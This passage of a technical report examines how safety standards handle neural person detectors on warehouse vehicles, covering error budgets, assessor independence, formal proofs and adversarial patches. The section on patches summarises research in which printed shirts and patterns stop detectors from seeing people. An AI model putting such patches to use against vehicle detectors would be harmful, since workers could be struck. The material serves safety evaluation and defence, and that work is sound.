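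Ratiu and colleagues identify the same weakness in general terms. A violated SPI shows that its claim is false, but a claim can also be false when its SPI is not violated. Safety cases are too large for every claim to have an indicator, and a warning may come too late for the developer to lower the speed limit, restrict the area or ground the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" that check the indicators themselves. One of these checks for losses that lower-level indicators gave no warning of, so it would expose a bad set of indicators only after a loss had occurred.

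SPIs also differ from run-time monitors, which track a single vehicle and can trigger a stop. Koopman and Kane point out that some violations are visible only across a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the allowed one or the start of a trend.

### Who checks the safety case

The independent assessor's role has grown since the first edition. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the development team at first assessed the technical substance itself, while an independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable. When the second edition appeared, Koopman, who later wrote *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), said that the independent assessor now has to examine the technical substance as well as the form.

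Under UL 4600, the independent assessor may work for the same company as the development team, at arm's length from it. Koopman has encouraged companies to use an outside firm, but the standard does not require it. Allowing an internal assessor is a weakness for a person detector, because an employee who rejects the robustness evidence may delay a product their employer wants to sell.

Outsiders may learn little from the assessment. Developers don't have to publish the safety case. Under the first edition, the assessment report covered how far the developer had met the requirements, but not the contents of the safety case. Koopman told Mobility Engineering in 2020 that only "the people in the room" know when the assessor has signed off.

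### Can a weak argument conform?

UL 4600 is a goal-based standard, so developers choose how to reach the goal and must justify their choice. Critics can object that this lets a developer conform with weak evidence of robustness, and the standard's definitions give the objection some support. A vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" refers to the overall risk determined in the safety case. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives latitude to whoever writes the safety case.

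Strong evidence for perception is also hard to produce. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider it infeasible to test on data that covers all potential real-world situations, as a meaningful false-negative rate would require. They work for Edge Case Research, which developed UL 4600 with UL, so the criticism comes from people close to the standard. They propose a limited test set chosen to cover the critical inputs.

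Defenders of the standard reply that an assessor can reject a claim the evidence doesn't support, even without a pass mark. Suppose a developer claims one miss in ten million encounters and has tested 10,000 independent encounters without a miss. With 95% confidence, that result only shows that the miss rate is below about three in 10,000, a bound 3,000 times the claimed rate. Any competent assessor should notice the gap and ask what else supports the claim. Defenders add that field indicators will eventually expose a false claim that the assessor accepted.

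Both replies work better against false claims than against modest ones. If the developer had claimed one miss in a million, the fleet that misses someone every 50 days would meet that claim, and its indicators would show no violation because their thresholds come from the same safety case. The assessor could still refuse to call the case compelling, but UL 4600 contains no figure to support that refusal.

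There is little public evidence of which outcome is more common. Uber's self-driving division published a "Safety Case Framework" in 2019, before the standard existed. A framework shows how a company would organise its claims, but judging the strength of an actual case requires the test results and the assessor's objections.

Two robotaxis had flaws that came to light only when they crashed, which gives some idea of what testing can miss, whatever standard the companies followed. Koopman and Widen describe one that hit the back of an articulated bus. It had detected the rear half, but its tracking system ignored that half in favour of the front. A false-negative rate for the detector alone would not have included this failure. The other struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, then pulled over and dragged them along the road.

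A fixed pass mark would also have problems, because no single miss rate suits both a slow pallet carrier and a truck, and developers might tune their detectors to the prescribed test. Koopman responded to the worry that it was too early for a standard by saying that UL 4600 doesn't require any specific technology or design. That is a good reason to leave the test method open, but a weaker reason not to set a limit on how many people a vehicle may fail to detect.

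The target can instead come from a product standard or a purchase contract. UL envisages that future standards for particular products will adapt UL 4600, and one for warehouse vehicles could set a maximum miss rate. Until then, a warehouse operator could require safety integrity level 2 in the purchase contract. The developer would then have to argue that the system meets that level, and the assessor could judge the evidence against it.

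## Three views on whether meeting the standards would be enough

None of the four publications sets a miss rate for person detectors, so a developer could follow them all and still not know whether the detector is good enough. Engineers and committees have taken three views on whether conformity is enough. The first is that it can be. The second is that present evidence can't support a safety integrity level for a detector working alone. The third is that the safety claim should rest on independent protection around the detector. Some authors support more than one of these views.

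### Conformity can be enough

This view starts from how engineers already treat ordinary software under IEC 61508. The draft of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a manufacturer claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate if the manufacturer has met all the requirements. An assessor can accept the code in the warehouse vehicle's brake controller on this basis. On this view, a neural network would need extra methods but not a new kind of argument, which is the reasoning behind Class II in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

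A second argument is that a detector's errors can be measured, unlike programming mistakes. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that many trained models are statistical, so their errors have a probability. Braband works for the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They would require an AI system to be "predictable in a statistical sense" and would give it a share of the permitted dangerous random failures, alongside the relays and processors.

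Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing one measured number with a threshold. In each group the number follows a bell curve, and a share α of the "left" objects falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The developers estimate the curve's mean and spread from samples. Each estimate has a probability γ of being worse than its confidence limit, so the total allowance for error is α + 2γ.

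At safety integrity level 1, a function that is rarely needed may fail on up to one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe divide this limit equally between the hardware and the classifier, 0.05 each. They then split the classifier's share into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies similar reasoning to detecting people. In the text reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, tests of human detection use a large database whose size and coverage follow from the target failure rate and the confidence interval. The database can include rare but dangerous events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. For example, a worker lying in an aisle would then be far more common in the test set than in the warehouse, so testers would have to reweight the results before comparing them with the target failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025)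 likewise bases the case for pedestrian detection on reaching a required level of performance "in a defined operating environment".

The most confident claim concerns railways. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) conclude that freight trains with obstacle detection that run without staff on open track are "certifiable today" if UL 4600 and ISO 21448 cover the neural network and the older railway standards cover the rest. They estimate a hazard rate below one per ten million hours, which meets safety integrity level 3. They limit the claim to speeds up to 120 km/h because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains, and they consider unattended high-speed passenger trains infeasible today.

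The allowance for failures is much smaller for the warehouse vehicle. If the network gets half of the level 2 allowance, it is allowed to miss one person in 20 million encounters. Under Braband and Schäbe's rule, that half must also cover the chance that the test results are misleading. If the developer divides it equally between misses and misleading results, testers need about 700 million independent encounters without a miss. A fleet of 100 vehicles that together have 20,000 encounters a day would take 96 years to reach that number. The usual 95% confidence level would not be enough, since a 5% chance of being misled is a million times the network's whole allowance.

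Records from use can't solve this problem quickly. Braband and Schäbe cite a scheme that requires 3 million failure-free hours for level 1 and 300 million for level 4, and report that such totals are hard to accumulate. The same fleet, working 20 hours a day, would need about four years to reach 3 million hours, and the detector and the conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the shape of the curves is known. They set other researchers a slightly harder problem, in which points on a plane belong to two classes and nobody knows the model that produced them. The task is to make a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard, using assumptions that someone can check in practice. They conclude that if this is impossible, at least some classes of AI algorithm can't be used in safety-related applications.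 Each point in their problem has two coordinates, whereas even a small camera image contains nearly a million numbers.

### A detector alone can't yet carry the claim

The first argument for conformity assumes that good development methods make good behaviour likely. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects this assumption for machine learning, because a model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A reviewer can see from ordinary code that the vehicle brakes when a distance falls below 1.5 metres, but can't tell from a training program that adjusts the parameters correctly whether the finished network will detect a crouching worker. On this view, rigorously following the techniques in IEC 61508 is not enough.

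A European standards committee has similar doubts. CENELEC TC 9X, which covers electrical and electronic systems for railways, drafted an amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716 in April 2026. The text in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* lists four challenges that the committee is not yet confident anyone can solve, either with existing techniques or with those under development:

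- **Training data.** It must include enough cases to make it unlikely that the system will meet a situation missing from the data.
- **Verification.** Testers can't know how much of a trained network their tests cover, and they can't fall back on static analysis, which checks a program without running it.
- **Validation.** Machine learning is useful because it generalises to cases nobody defined, but this makes it hard to check that the network has learned the correct function.
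- **Adversarial attacks.** The committee groups these with "missing causality", the concern that a network learns which features occur together without learning why.

The amendment is guidance. It adds no technical requirements and doesn't rule out machine learning in safety functions. The committee expects developers to keep the established techniques for high-integrity software and supplement them to cover the learning process and the trained network.

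The robustness evidence for a person detector has the gaps one would expect if this view were right. Stability proofs are local and test results depend on the chosen domain, so neither establishes the worst case across everything the camera might record. ISO/IEC TR 5469 acknowledges that statistical evaluation provides "no hard upper bound for error rate", only a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs.

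Failure data for relays also depend on the conditions of use, as supporters of the first view could reply. But engineers know which conditions matter for a relay, such as temperature, electrical load and the number of switching operations. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter for a neural detector, and even the pattern of a floor might be one of them. The lack of such a list is a stronger argument against certifying a detector used alone than the fact that it sometimes fails, since every safety function sometimes fails.

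### What IEC 61508-3 says about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, from 2010, seems at first to support the second view. Its table of software architecture techniques includes "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", which is graded "NR", or not recommended, at levels 2 to 4, according to Braband and Schäbe. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the technique is neither recommended nor discouraged at level 1. The technique would therefore not be recommended for a protective stop at level 2.

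But the entry may not apply to person detection. Braband and Schäbe read it as referring to AI that responds to faults in a control system, for example by working around a broken part. Such a system would be unpredictable just when something had gone wrong. The next entry in the table, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grade for levels 2 to 4. Their reading also fits Part 7 of the standard, which describes AI for fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision. A network that detects people performs part of the system's intended function and doesn't correct faults, so the entry is weak evidence about detectors in either direction.

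A third edition is nearly finished. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on the software part closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. IEC doesn't list AI among the main changes to the software part, and the 2025 draft's only AI provisions were references to outside guidance.

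The new edition adopts the technology classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469. The draft scope of Part 1, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I algorithms directly and Class II algorithms only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't include Class III algorithms, although a note allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs them. The 2025 draft of the software part was worded less carefully and listed all three classes as covered.

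This is progress for the first view, because a general functional safety standard would give Class II networks a route to conformity. But that route depends on TS 22440, which is still unpublished. If IEC publishes the general standard first, it will refer developers of person detectors to requirements they can't yet follow.

### Certify the system, not the detector

The third view avoids much of this dispute by relying less on the network. ISO/IEC TR 5469 opens its clause on control measures with the principle that an architecture able to tolerate failures is "preferable than improving AI quality only". On the warehouse vehicle, a laser scanner could stop the drive regardless of the network's output. If the scanner protected everyone in the vehicle's path, the safety claim would not depend on the network's miss rate, and an assessor could evaluate the scanner with established methods.

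Braband and Schäbe reach the same conclusion. After working through the error budget, they see only two ways to avoid an extensive safety assessment of the AI. Either the AI has no safety role, or a "sufficiently simple" conventional system with the necessary integrity level checks all its dangerous decisions and blocks harmful ones. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) is more moderate, recommending diversity and defence in depth "to reduce the trust needed for specific ML components", though the network would still need some evidence of its own.

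How much evidence is needed depends on how the developer divides the safety claim between the network and its monitor. Automotive integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component responsible for a level D function with a simpler monitor at level B and a verified way to reach a safe state. But ISO 26262 lets developers split a level D requirement into two level B requirements only if the two elements are independent and each meets its share. The developer would therefore still have to verify the network, though only to level B. If the developer didn't count the network toward the requirement, the monitor would have to meet level D on its own.

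Peleska and colleagues rely on architecture as well as an error budget. They confine AI to the part of the train that perceives obstacles and leave the braking decisions to conventional control. Three camera-based modules, each with two channels, must agree, or the system falls back to a safe state. The estimate requires the modules to fail independently. Independent modules that each missed one obstacle in 1,000 would all miss the same one only once in a billion. But if every module missed the same one obstacle in 100,000, perhaps because it was the same grey as the track bed, the combined miss rate would be at least 10,000 times higher.

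A more practical objection is that when someone leans into the vehicle's path above the scanner's beam, the network is again their only protection, and these are the cases that justified buying the camera. The manufacturer could add a second scanner at chest height or slow the vehicle down where people lean over. Either measure may be sensible, but each reduces the benefit of using a camera.

The third view is therefore the most convincing when the independent protection covers the whole hazard and the network mainly improves productivity. The developer still has to answer the second view if the network must detect people whom nothing else can detect.

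### The questions that divide them

The draft scope of the new IEC 61508 series, published by BSI, requires developers to consider malevolent actions in the hazard and risk analysis, but the series has no requirements of its own for dealing with them afterwards. Attacks are a problem for the first view because nobody can assign them a reliable rate. They are easier to address under the third view, because an adversarial patch does not stop a laser scanner from detecting a person's legs.

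Under the first view, formal proof is unnecessary if the statistics are good enough. The second view would be much weaker if a solver could verify a detector across its whole domain instead of only in small regions around chosen images. Proof is more realistic under the third view, because engineers would need it only for a monitor or a voting circuit, which can be small enough to analyse completely.

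**Do test results over a domain carry over to use?** According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a "key assumption" of statistical evaluation is that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in use. An error budget is useless unless this assumption holds. A developer who splits the claim between a network and a monitor also depends on it, because the evidence for the network's part still comes from tests.

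A run-time monitor can catch some of the remaining failures by stopping the vehicle when the image is too dark or the network's confidence is low. Errors are harder to catch when the image looks normal and the network reports with high confidence that an occupied aisle is empty. A monitor that examines the same image may also miss the worker, and one with its own sensor can help only if that sensor detects the worker.

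## Whether the standards require evidence against adversarial patches

An adversarial patch prevents a protective stop only if it works on a moving person, in front of a real camera, until the vehicle is too close to stop in time. Researchers have tested printed patterns on person detectors since 2019. The patterns have become much more effective, but many still fail when the wearer turns, moves away or is viewed by a different detector.

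### Early tests: a cardboard square and a T-shirt

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a pattern about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of their body. They pasted it digitally onto photographs of pedestrians and ran YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, on the results. YOLOv2 detected 26% of the people it had detected in the unaltered photographs. With a square of random noise in the same place, it still detected 87%, so most of the loss came from the particular pattern rather than from covering part of the body. They also filmed people holding a printed copy, which seemed to work well, but they gave no success rate.

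Clothing is a harder test because it creases as the wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a pattern on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it, indoors and outdoors. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 57% of the video frames, and Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, in 47%. The digital versions reached 74% and 61%. The earlier cardboard pattern, printed on the same kind of shirt, reached 18% and 14%.

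The T-shirt worked best within about 4 metres of the camera and when the wearer was turned no more than 20 degrees away from it. It hid a running person more often (63%) than a sitting one (32%), because sitting covers part of the print. A pattern designed for one of the two detectors fooled the other in only 10 to 13% of digital frames.

An attack's success rate per frame doesn't directly give the rate of collisions. In the earlier reachability example, the warehouse vehicle had to detect a standing worker in at least one of eleven images. If the images were independent, a worker whose shirt hid them in 57% of images would be missed eleven times in a row about once in 500 approaches. But successive images show the same shirt at nearly the same angle, so long runs of misses are probably more common than that. Even once in 500 is 20,000 times the rate that safety integrity level 2 allows,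 although that limit applies to all encounters and hardly anyone wears such a shirt.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, covered most of the body with a patterned shirt and trousers. Two actors wearing the clothes turned in circles 4 metres from a camera, and Faster R-CNN missed them in 96% of frames. The researchers then added nine published defences to the detector, one at a time, and the miss rate was still at least 65% with each. A frame counted as a miss unless a confident detection overlapped the actor by more than half, so some of these misses may have been slightly misplaced boxes, for which a vehicle could still have stopped.

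*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports the test most like the warehouse, in which a car approached a standing pedestrian at about 7 km/h, close to the example vehicle's 2 metres per second. The pedestrian wore an A4 sheet on their chest while a phone filmed from inside the car. With a blank sheet, the detector reported the person with more than 90% confidence. With the new pattern, the compact detector YOLOv4-tiny lost the person for 2.3 seconds, from about 4 metres away until contact. Three older patterns caused gaps of 0.17 to 0.40 seconds.

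At ten images a second, a gap of 2.3 seconds is 23 missed images, and a vehicle that relied on this detector alone would not brake in time unless it retained an earlier detection of the person from further away. A gap of 0.4 seconds is four missed images, which usually leaves time to stop, but not if the worker steps out 1.3 metres ahead, because the vehicle then has two images at most. The result points to a possible danger but is weak evidence of its size, because it comes from a simple trial with one pedestrian who stood still and faced the car.

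Some warehouses also have cameras near the ceiling. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothes to make detectors that use high-mounted cameras miss the wearer in long unbroken runs. They report a 74.8% success rate in physical tests on a YOLO detector, whose average confidence fell from 84% to 39%.

More recent detectors are also vulnerable, at least to digital patches. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, reduced the average precision of YOLOv9 from 100% to 7%. However, they tested printed copies only at 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera. A vehicle that needs 1 metre to stop should detect the wearer from much farther away than that, so these trials show little about whether it would detect them in time.

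### Where patches fail

In other tests, patches were much weaker in practice. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes an unusually careful experiment in which life-sized cardboard figures carried a screen, so every pattern appeared in the same place under the same light. The patches' effect tended to shrink, though erratically, as the distance increased from 2 to 9 metres. With real people, the patches failed under most changes of position and rotation. The researchers also ran physical tests on detectors other than the one the patches were made for, but found the results too weak to report.

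Printing alone can remove most of an adversarial patch's effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), two older kinds of patch reduced YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 when added digitally, but only to 0.88 as printed stickers. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's average precision on printed patches recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attacks.

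Viewing angle has less predictable effects. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached patches to road signs and household objects and photographed them from many positions. The patches fooled an image classifier in 45% of the photographs. They succeeded in only 0.2% of those taken within 1 metre and at more than 45 degrees, although the usual digital test, which pastes a patch into an image, predicted 60%. At the same angles but between 1 and 3 metres away, they succeeded in 67%. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a patch seen from the side is harmless, and a digital test can be badly wrong about which viewing positions are dangerous.

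The patches' weak performance reduces the danger most for a vehicle that detects people early, since it may still detect someone wearing a patch at 8 metres. It reduces the danger less where racks hide people until they are close to the vehicle.

### What clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 asks

Clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, separates attacks on software from attacks on a model. An attack on software makes the program malfunction, for example by overflowing a block of memory. For such attacks, the clause refers developers to ordinary security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and ISA/IEC 62443. An attack on a model, such as a patch, makes the software compute the wrong output even though it is working as designed. According to the clause, best practice and existing standards for non-AI systems "are not sufficient" for attacks of this second kind.

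Under the clause, developers should evaluate the net effect of attacks on functional safety, taking into account the camera, any image processing before the network, and the possible attackers and victims. They should then decide whether they need countermeasures and how strong these should be, as the clause doesn't prescribe a defence.

According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, attacks generally carry over well from one type of model to another, and public collections of trained models make practical attacks seem "very likely". The printed patches only partly support this, since several lost most of their effect on a different detector. A manufacturer may therefore gain some protection by keeping its network secret, but less if the network is a lightly retrained public one, because an attacker can obtain a very similar network.

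For the warehouse vehicle, the evaluation could consist of driving at 2 metres per second towards a dummy in patterned clothes and recording the longest run of images in which the detector misses it. The result would depend heavily on the pattern. One defence that Zhang and colleagues tested was adversarial training. Clothes designed for the undefended detector fooled the trained one in only 5% of frames, but clothes designed for the trained detector fooled it in 77%. A developer who tested only with the older pattern could therefore report in good faith, but wrongly, that the detector was robust.

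### A worker's shirt and a visitor's vest

Under clause 8.5, omitting protection is sometimes appropriate if the only possible victims are also the possible attackers. A worker who dislikes waiting while vehicles stop for them might buy a shirt that makes the detector miss them. If a vehicle then hits that worker, the attacker and victim are the same person, and the exemption seems to apply.

The argument for excluding adversarial patches because an attacker would mainly endanger themselves is weaker than it looks. The worker may have bought the shirt for its colours, without knowing what it does, and so not be an attacker. A vehicle that hits someone can also shed its load on a colleague. Safety engineers don't usually accept this argument for other protective devices either. A worker who tapes down the switch on a machine guard mainly endangers themselves, but designers still have to make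 this difficult, because people under time pressure do it.

Suppose that someone with a grudge gives a visitor a patterned safety vest. The visitor has attacked nobody, so the exemption does not apply. Clothes can be lent and the clause refers to *possible* victims, so a manufacturer can rarely rely on the exemption in a shared workplace. It might apply in a locked area where one trained person works alone. Elsewhere, the manufacturer has to evaluate the effect of a patch, though it may still conclude that an attack is too unlikely to justify a countermeasure.

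### When resistance to attack makes a detector less safe

Two notes in clause 8.5 state that the properties that protect against malicious inputs, and those that make a system resilient to adversarial attacks, "are contradictory to those that ensure functional safety properties". The notes give no example, and the second leaves the matter to a higher level of "system suitability considerations". "Contradictory" is too strong, since resistance to attack and functional safety are often compatible, but recent tests show conflicts between them.

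Some defences search the image for a suspected patch and remove it. If they mistake ordinary clothing for a patch, they may remove the evidence that a person is there. Zhang and colleagues tested such a defence on people in clothes with a random, non-adversarial texture, and it reduced average precision from 89% to 48%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that another defence, PAD, is prone to mistaking people for patches. On a site with no attackers, either defence could cause more missed workers than it prevented.

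Adversarial training did better on the random texture, with an average precision of 94%. But Zhang and colleagues found that the trained detector performed worse at greater distances, and attributed this to its weakness on small objects. A worker far down an aisle appears small in the image, so the developer has to test a defended detector again on people in ordinary clothes, at every distance that matters. Someone responsible for the whole vehicle then has to weigh the losses against the gains.

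### Where the other documents leave the attacker

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a failure to detect a person because of a patterned shirt would probably count as a functional insufficiency, whether or not anyone intended it. On that reading, a developer should look for adversarial patches during the safety analysis. But none of the standard's clause titles mention attacks or security, and the closest one concerns guidance for safe operation and preventing misuse.

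A stability proof under ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers a patch only if ε is large enough. A patch can turn white pixels black, which is a far larger change than the ε = 0.1 in the earlier example. Proofs for such large changes have their own limits.

Of the four documents, UL 4600 is the clearest about attackers.

| Document | Are deliberate patterns in scope? | What a developer has to show about them |
|---|---|---|
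| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes, for their effect on functional safety | Nothing binding; the guidance is to evaluate the effect first |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not named in any clause title, but a resulting miss fits "functional insufficiency" | Depends on the safety requirements the developer derives |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Only if the pattern lies within the chosen region | Stability within that region |
| UL 4600 | Yes, as malicious physical acts | An argument that the risk is acceptable, and a security plan |

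A developer can therefore conform to UL 4600 only by addressing the attacker, but even UL 4600 sets no maximum success rate for patches. ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes tests with adversarial examples from the middle level of its graded list upward, but only as guidance.

Many safety engineers would prefer to leave attacks to security standards, such as ISA/IEC 62443 for industrial control systems and ISO/SAE 21434 for road vehicles. This division makes sense because sabotage does not occur at a reliable rate, and security specialists are used to judging motive, access and effort instead.

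An adversarial patch reaches the detector through the camera lens, so the attacker needs no access to the control system, and passwords and network barriers do not stop the attack. A security team working to ISO/SAE 21434 could include a patterned shirt among its threat scenarios and rate the attack's feasibility, but it would still need the people who test the detector to determine how the shirt affects that particular model. If each team assumes that the other is responsible for the patch, nobody tests it. A sensible split would be for the safety team to measure the patch's effect and the security team to judge how likely someone is to try the attack.

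### Patches without an attacker

Adversarial patches may matter even where nobody intends harm. A patch on the chest leaves the head, arms and legs visible, and a human observer can easily see the person. If a detector misses the person, it must rely on features that the patch disturbs. Ordinary clothes vary in some of the same features, so some of them might also hide their wearers from the detector. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions "adversarial examples of natural origin", but the only natural causes it discusses are sensor noise and hardware failures.

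It is uncertain which features image networks depend on. Huang and colleagues cite older research that found a bias towards texture, and newer experiments that found the networks depend mainly on local shapes. Printed fabric is the danger if texture matters most, but if shape does, a carried box or a loose coat may be worse than any print.

The best available check is a random pattern, which several researchers used as a control. In the first three rows of the table, the score without any pattern is 100%, because the detector's own results on the unaltered images serve as the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues give no score for plain clothing.

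| Detector | Measure | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | People still detected | 87% | 26% | Thys and colleagues |
| YOLOv2 | Average precision | 92% | 16% | *Dynamically Optimized Clusters* |
| DETR | Average precision | 78% | 49% (made for YOLOv2) | *Dynamically Optimized Clusters* |
| Faster R-CNN | Average precision | 89% | 0.03% | Zhang and colleagues |
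| FCOS | Average precision | 64% | 0.05% | Zhang and colleagues |

Most of these results count against the argument. An optimised pattern comes from a long search, and a random one does far less damage. But for DETR, a detector with a different design from YOLO, the random pattern caused nearly half as much loss as the optimised one. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, which used mostly driving images, random patterns completely hid at least one person from the detector in 16 to 23% of images, depending on the detector. The paper didn't compare these patterns with a plain square, so some of the effect may come simply from covering part of a small figure.

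There is also slight evidence that accidental and deliberate failures share a cause. The average precision of FCOS on random textures was 92% with adversarial training and 64% without it. However, Zhang and colleagues took the adversarially trained network from earlier research, so other differences between the two networks may explain part of the gain.

Natural disturbances alone may do more damage than a patch made for a different network. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches reduced YOLOv8's average precision on a general image collection from 37% to 33%. Adding natural noise reduced it further, to 16%. There is no result for noise alone, so the noise could have caused nearly all of the second drop.

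None of these experiments used a realistic range of clothes. Fine random noise looks almost uniform from a few metres away, whereas real garments have stripes, logos and large blocks of colour. The controls suggest that most clothes are harmless, but a safety function has to cope with the exceptions. Suppose one worker in 10,000 owns a jacket that hides them from the detector in half of their encounters with it. The detector would then miss people about once in 20,000 encounters because of that jacket alone, 500 times the limit for level 2. A test set of 10,000 people would probably contain one such jacket or none.

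Adversarial patches are therefore a good reason to test clothing, but poor evidence of how often clothing causes misses. A developer can measure that more directly by photographing the same person in the same place, wearing the coats, vests and printed shirts that people wear at the site, and comparing the miss rates for each garment. This would also reveal patterns that cause misses without being designed to, provided they appear on the garments tested.

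## How much of a person detector's behaviour can be proved

A test with a patterned shirt shows how a detector responds to that shirt, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a defined region. In principle, one proof could therefore rule out all harmful noise, or even all harmful shirts. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes such proofs, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists related methods for high requirements. But researchers developed most of the tools for image classifiers, and person detection is a harder task.

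### What a detector adds to the problem

To prove a classifier stable, an engineer has to show that one label keeps the highest score. A detector must also locate each object by drawing a box around it. YOLO networks divide the image into a grid and predict boxes and class probabilities in a single pass (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). A small version built for a verification competition has a 13 by 13 grid with five boxes per cell, so it produces 845 candidate boxes, described by 21,125 numbers, even for an image that shows only one person.

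The network usually produces several candidate boxes for the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. A small change to the image can therefore change the result abruptly. Suppose two workers stand close together, their boxes overlap by 0.49, and the limit is 0.5. A tiny change to the image could raise the overlap to 0.51, and the worker with the lower score would then disappear from the output, although the network had detected both. If that worker is the nearer one, the vehicle may stop too late.

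A proof for the whole detector has to cover every possible outcome of these comparisons, and 845 candidates form more than 350,000 pairs. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that current formal methods generally don't cover duplicate suppression and that earlier work on detectors used simplified models.

Image size is another difficulty, because a detector has to find a distant worker in a large scene. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains 1,228,800 input values, while one of 52 by 52 pixels contains only 8,112. The smaller image is far easier to analyse but of little use on a vehicle. With a 90-degree field of view, it would show a 1.7-metre-tall worker 5 metres away at a height of only about 9 pixels.

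### Stating the property

Researchers first have to define what counts as still detecting the person. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a YOLO benchmark in which at least one box must still predict the same object, with confidence above a preset threshold, under every allowed perturbation. This suits a protective stop, because the vehicle can brake for any confident box. However, the property applies to the network's raw output, before duplicate suppression, so a proof would not rule out that step removing the nearer worker's box.

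Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, also check the position of the box. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, and their network locates a runway for a landing aircraft. Let *B*(*x′*) be the highest-scoring box for a changed image *x′*, and *G* the true box. The network is stable around the original image if

for all *x′* in the allowed region, IoU(*B*(*x′*), *G*) ≥ *t*

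IoU is intersection over union, the measure of overlap from the stop-sign example. In the experiments, *t* is 0.5.

Existing tools can calculate a range for each of the box's four coordinates, but IoU is not a linear function of those coordinates, so it needs a separate step. Suppose a worker's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the predicted box matches it exactly, and a perturbation can move each edge by up to 4 pixels. The smallest possible overlap is 32 × 92 = 2,944 pixels, and the largest possible predicted box is 48 × 108 = 5,184 pixels. Simple interval arithmetic combines these two figures and gives a lower limit of

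2,944 / (4,000 + 5,184 − 2,944) = 0.47

This is below 0.5, so the proof fails. But the predicted box can't have its largest area and its smallest overlap at the same time. Cohen and colleagues show that the lowest IoU always occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. In this example, the smallest box has the lowest IoU, 0.74, so the detection is stable.

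At one noise level, the exact calculation proved 97% of the runway network's images stable, compared with 25% for simple interval arithmetic. *COMMIT* (2024), which covers detectors that combine several sensors, divides a lower bound on the shared volume of two boxes by a separate upper bound on their combined volume. That calculation may be too pessimistic for the same reason as interval arithmetic.

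As with the stop signs, overlap is a poor guide to distance. A box around only the upper half of a worker has an IoU of 0.5, but a distance estimated from its height would be twice the true distance. The developer could instead try to prove that the height of the box stays within limits derived from the stopping distance. This would be more relevant to the stop, and it would be easier to prove because height is the difference between two coordinates.

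### What current tools achieve

The runway network takes images of 256 by 256 pixels and outputs a single box, so it needs no duplicate suppression. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather.

| Change allowed | Images proved stable |
|---|---|
| Each pixel value by up to 0.0004 | 97.2% |
| Each pixel value by up to 0.0006 | 75.0% |
| Each pixel value by up to 0.0008 | 27.8% |
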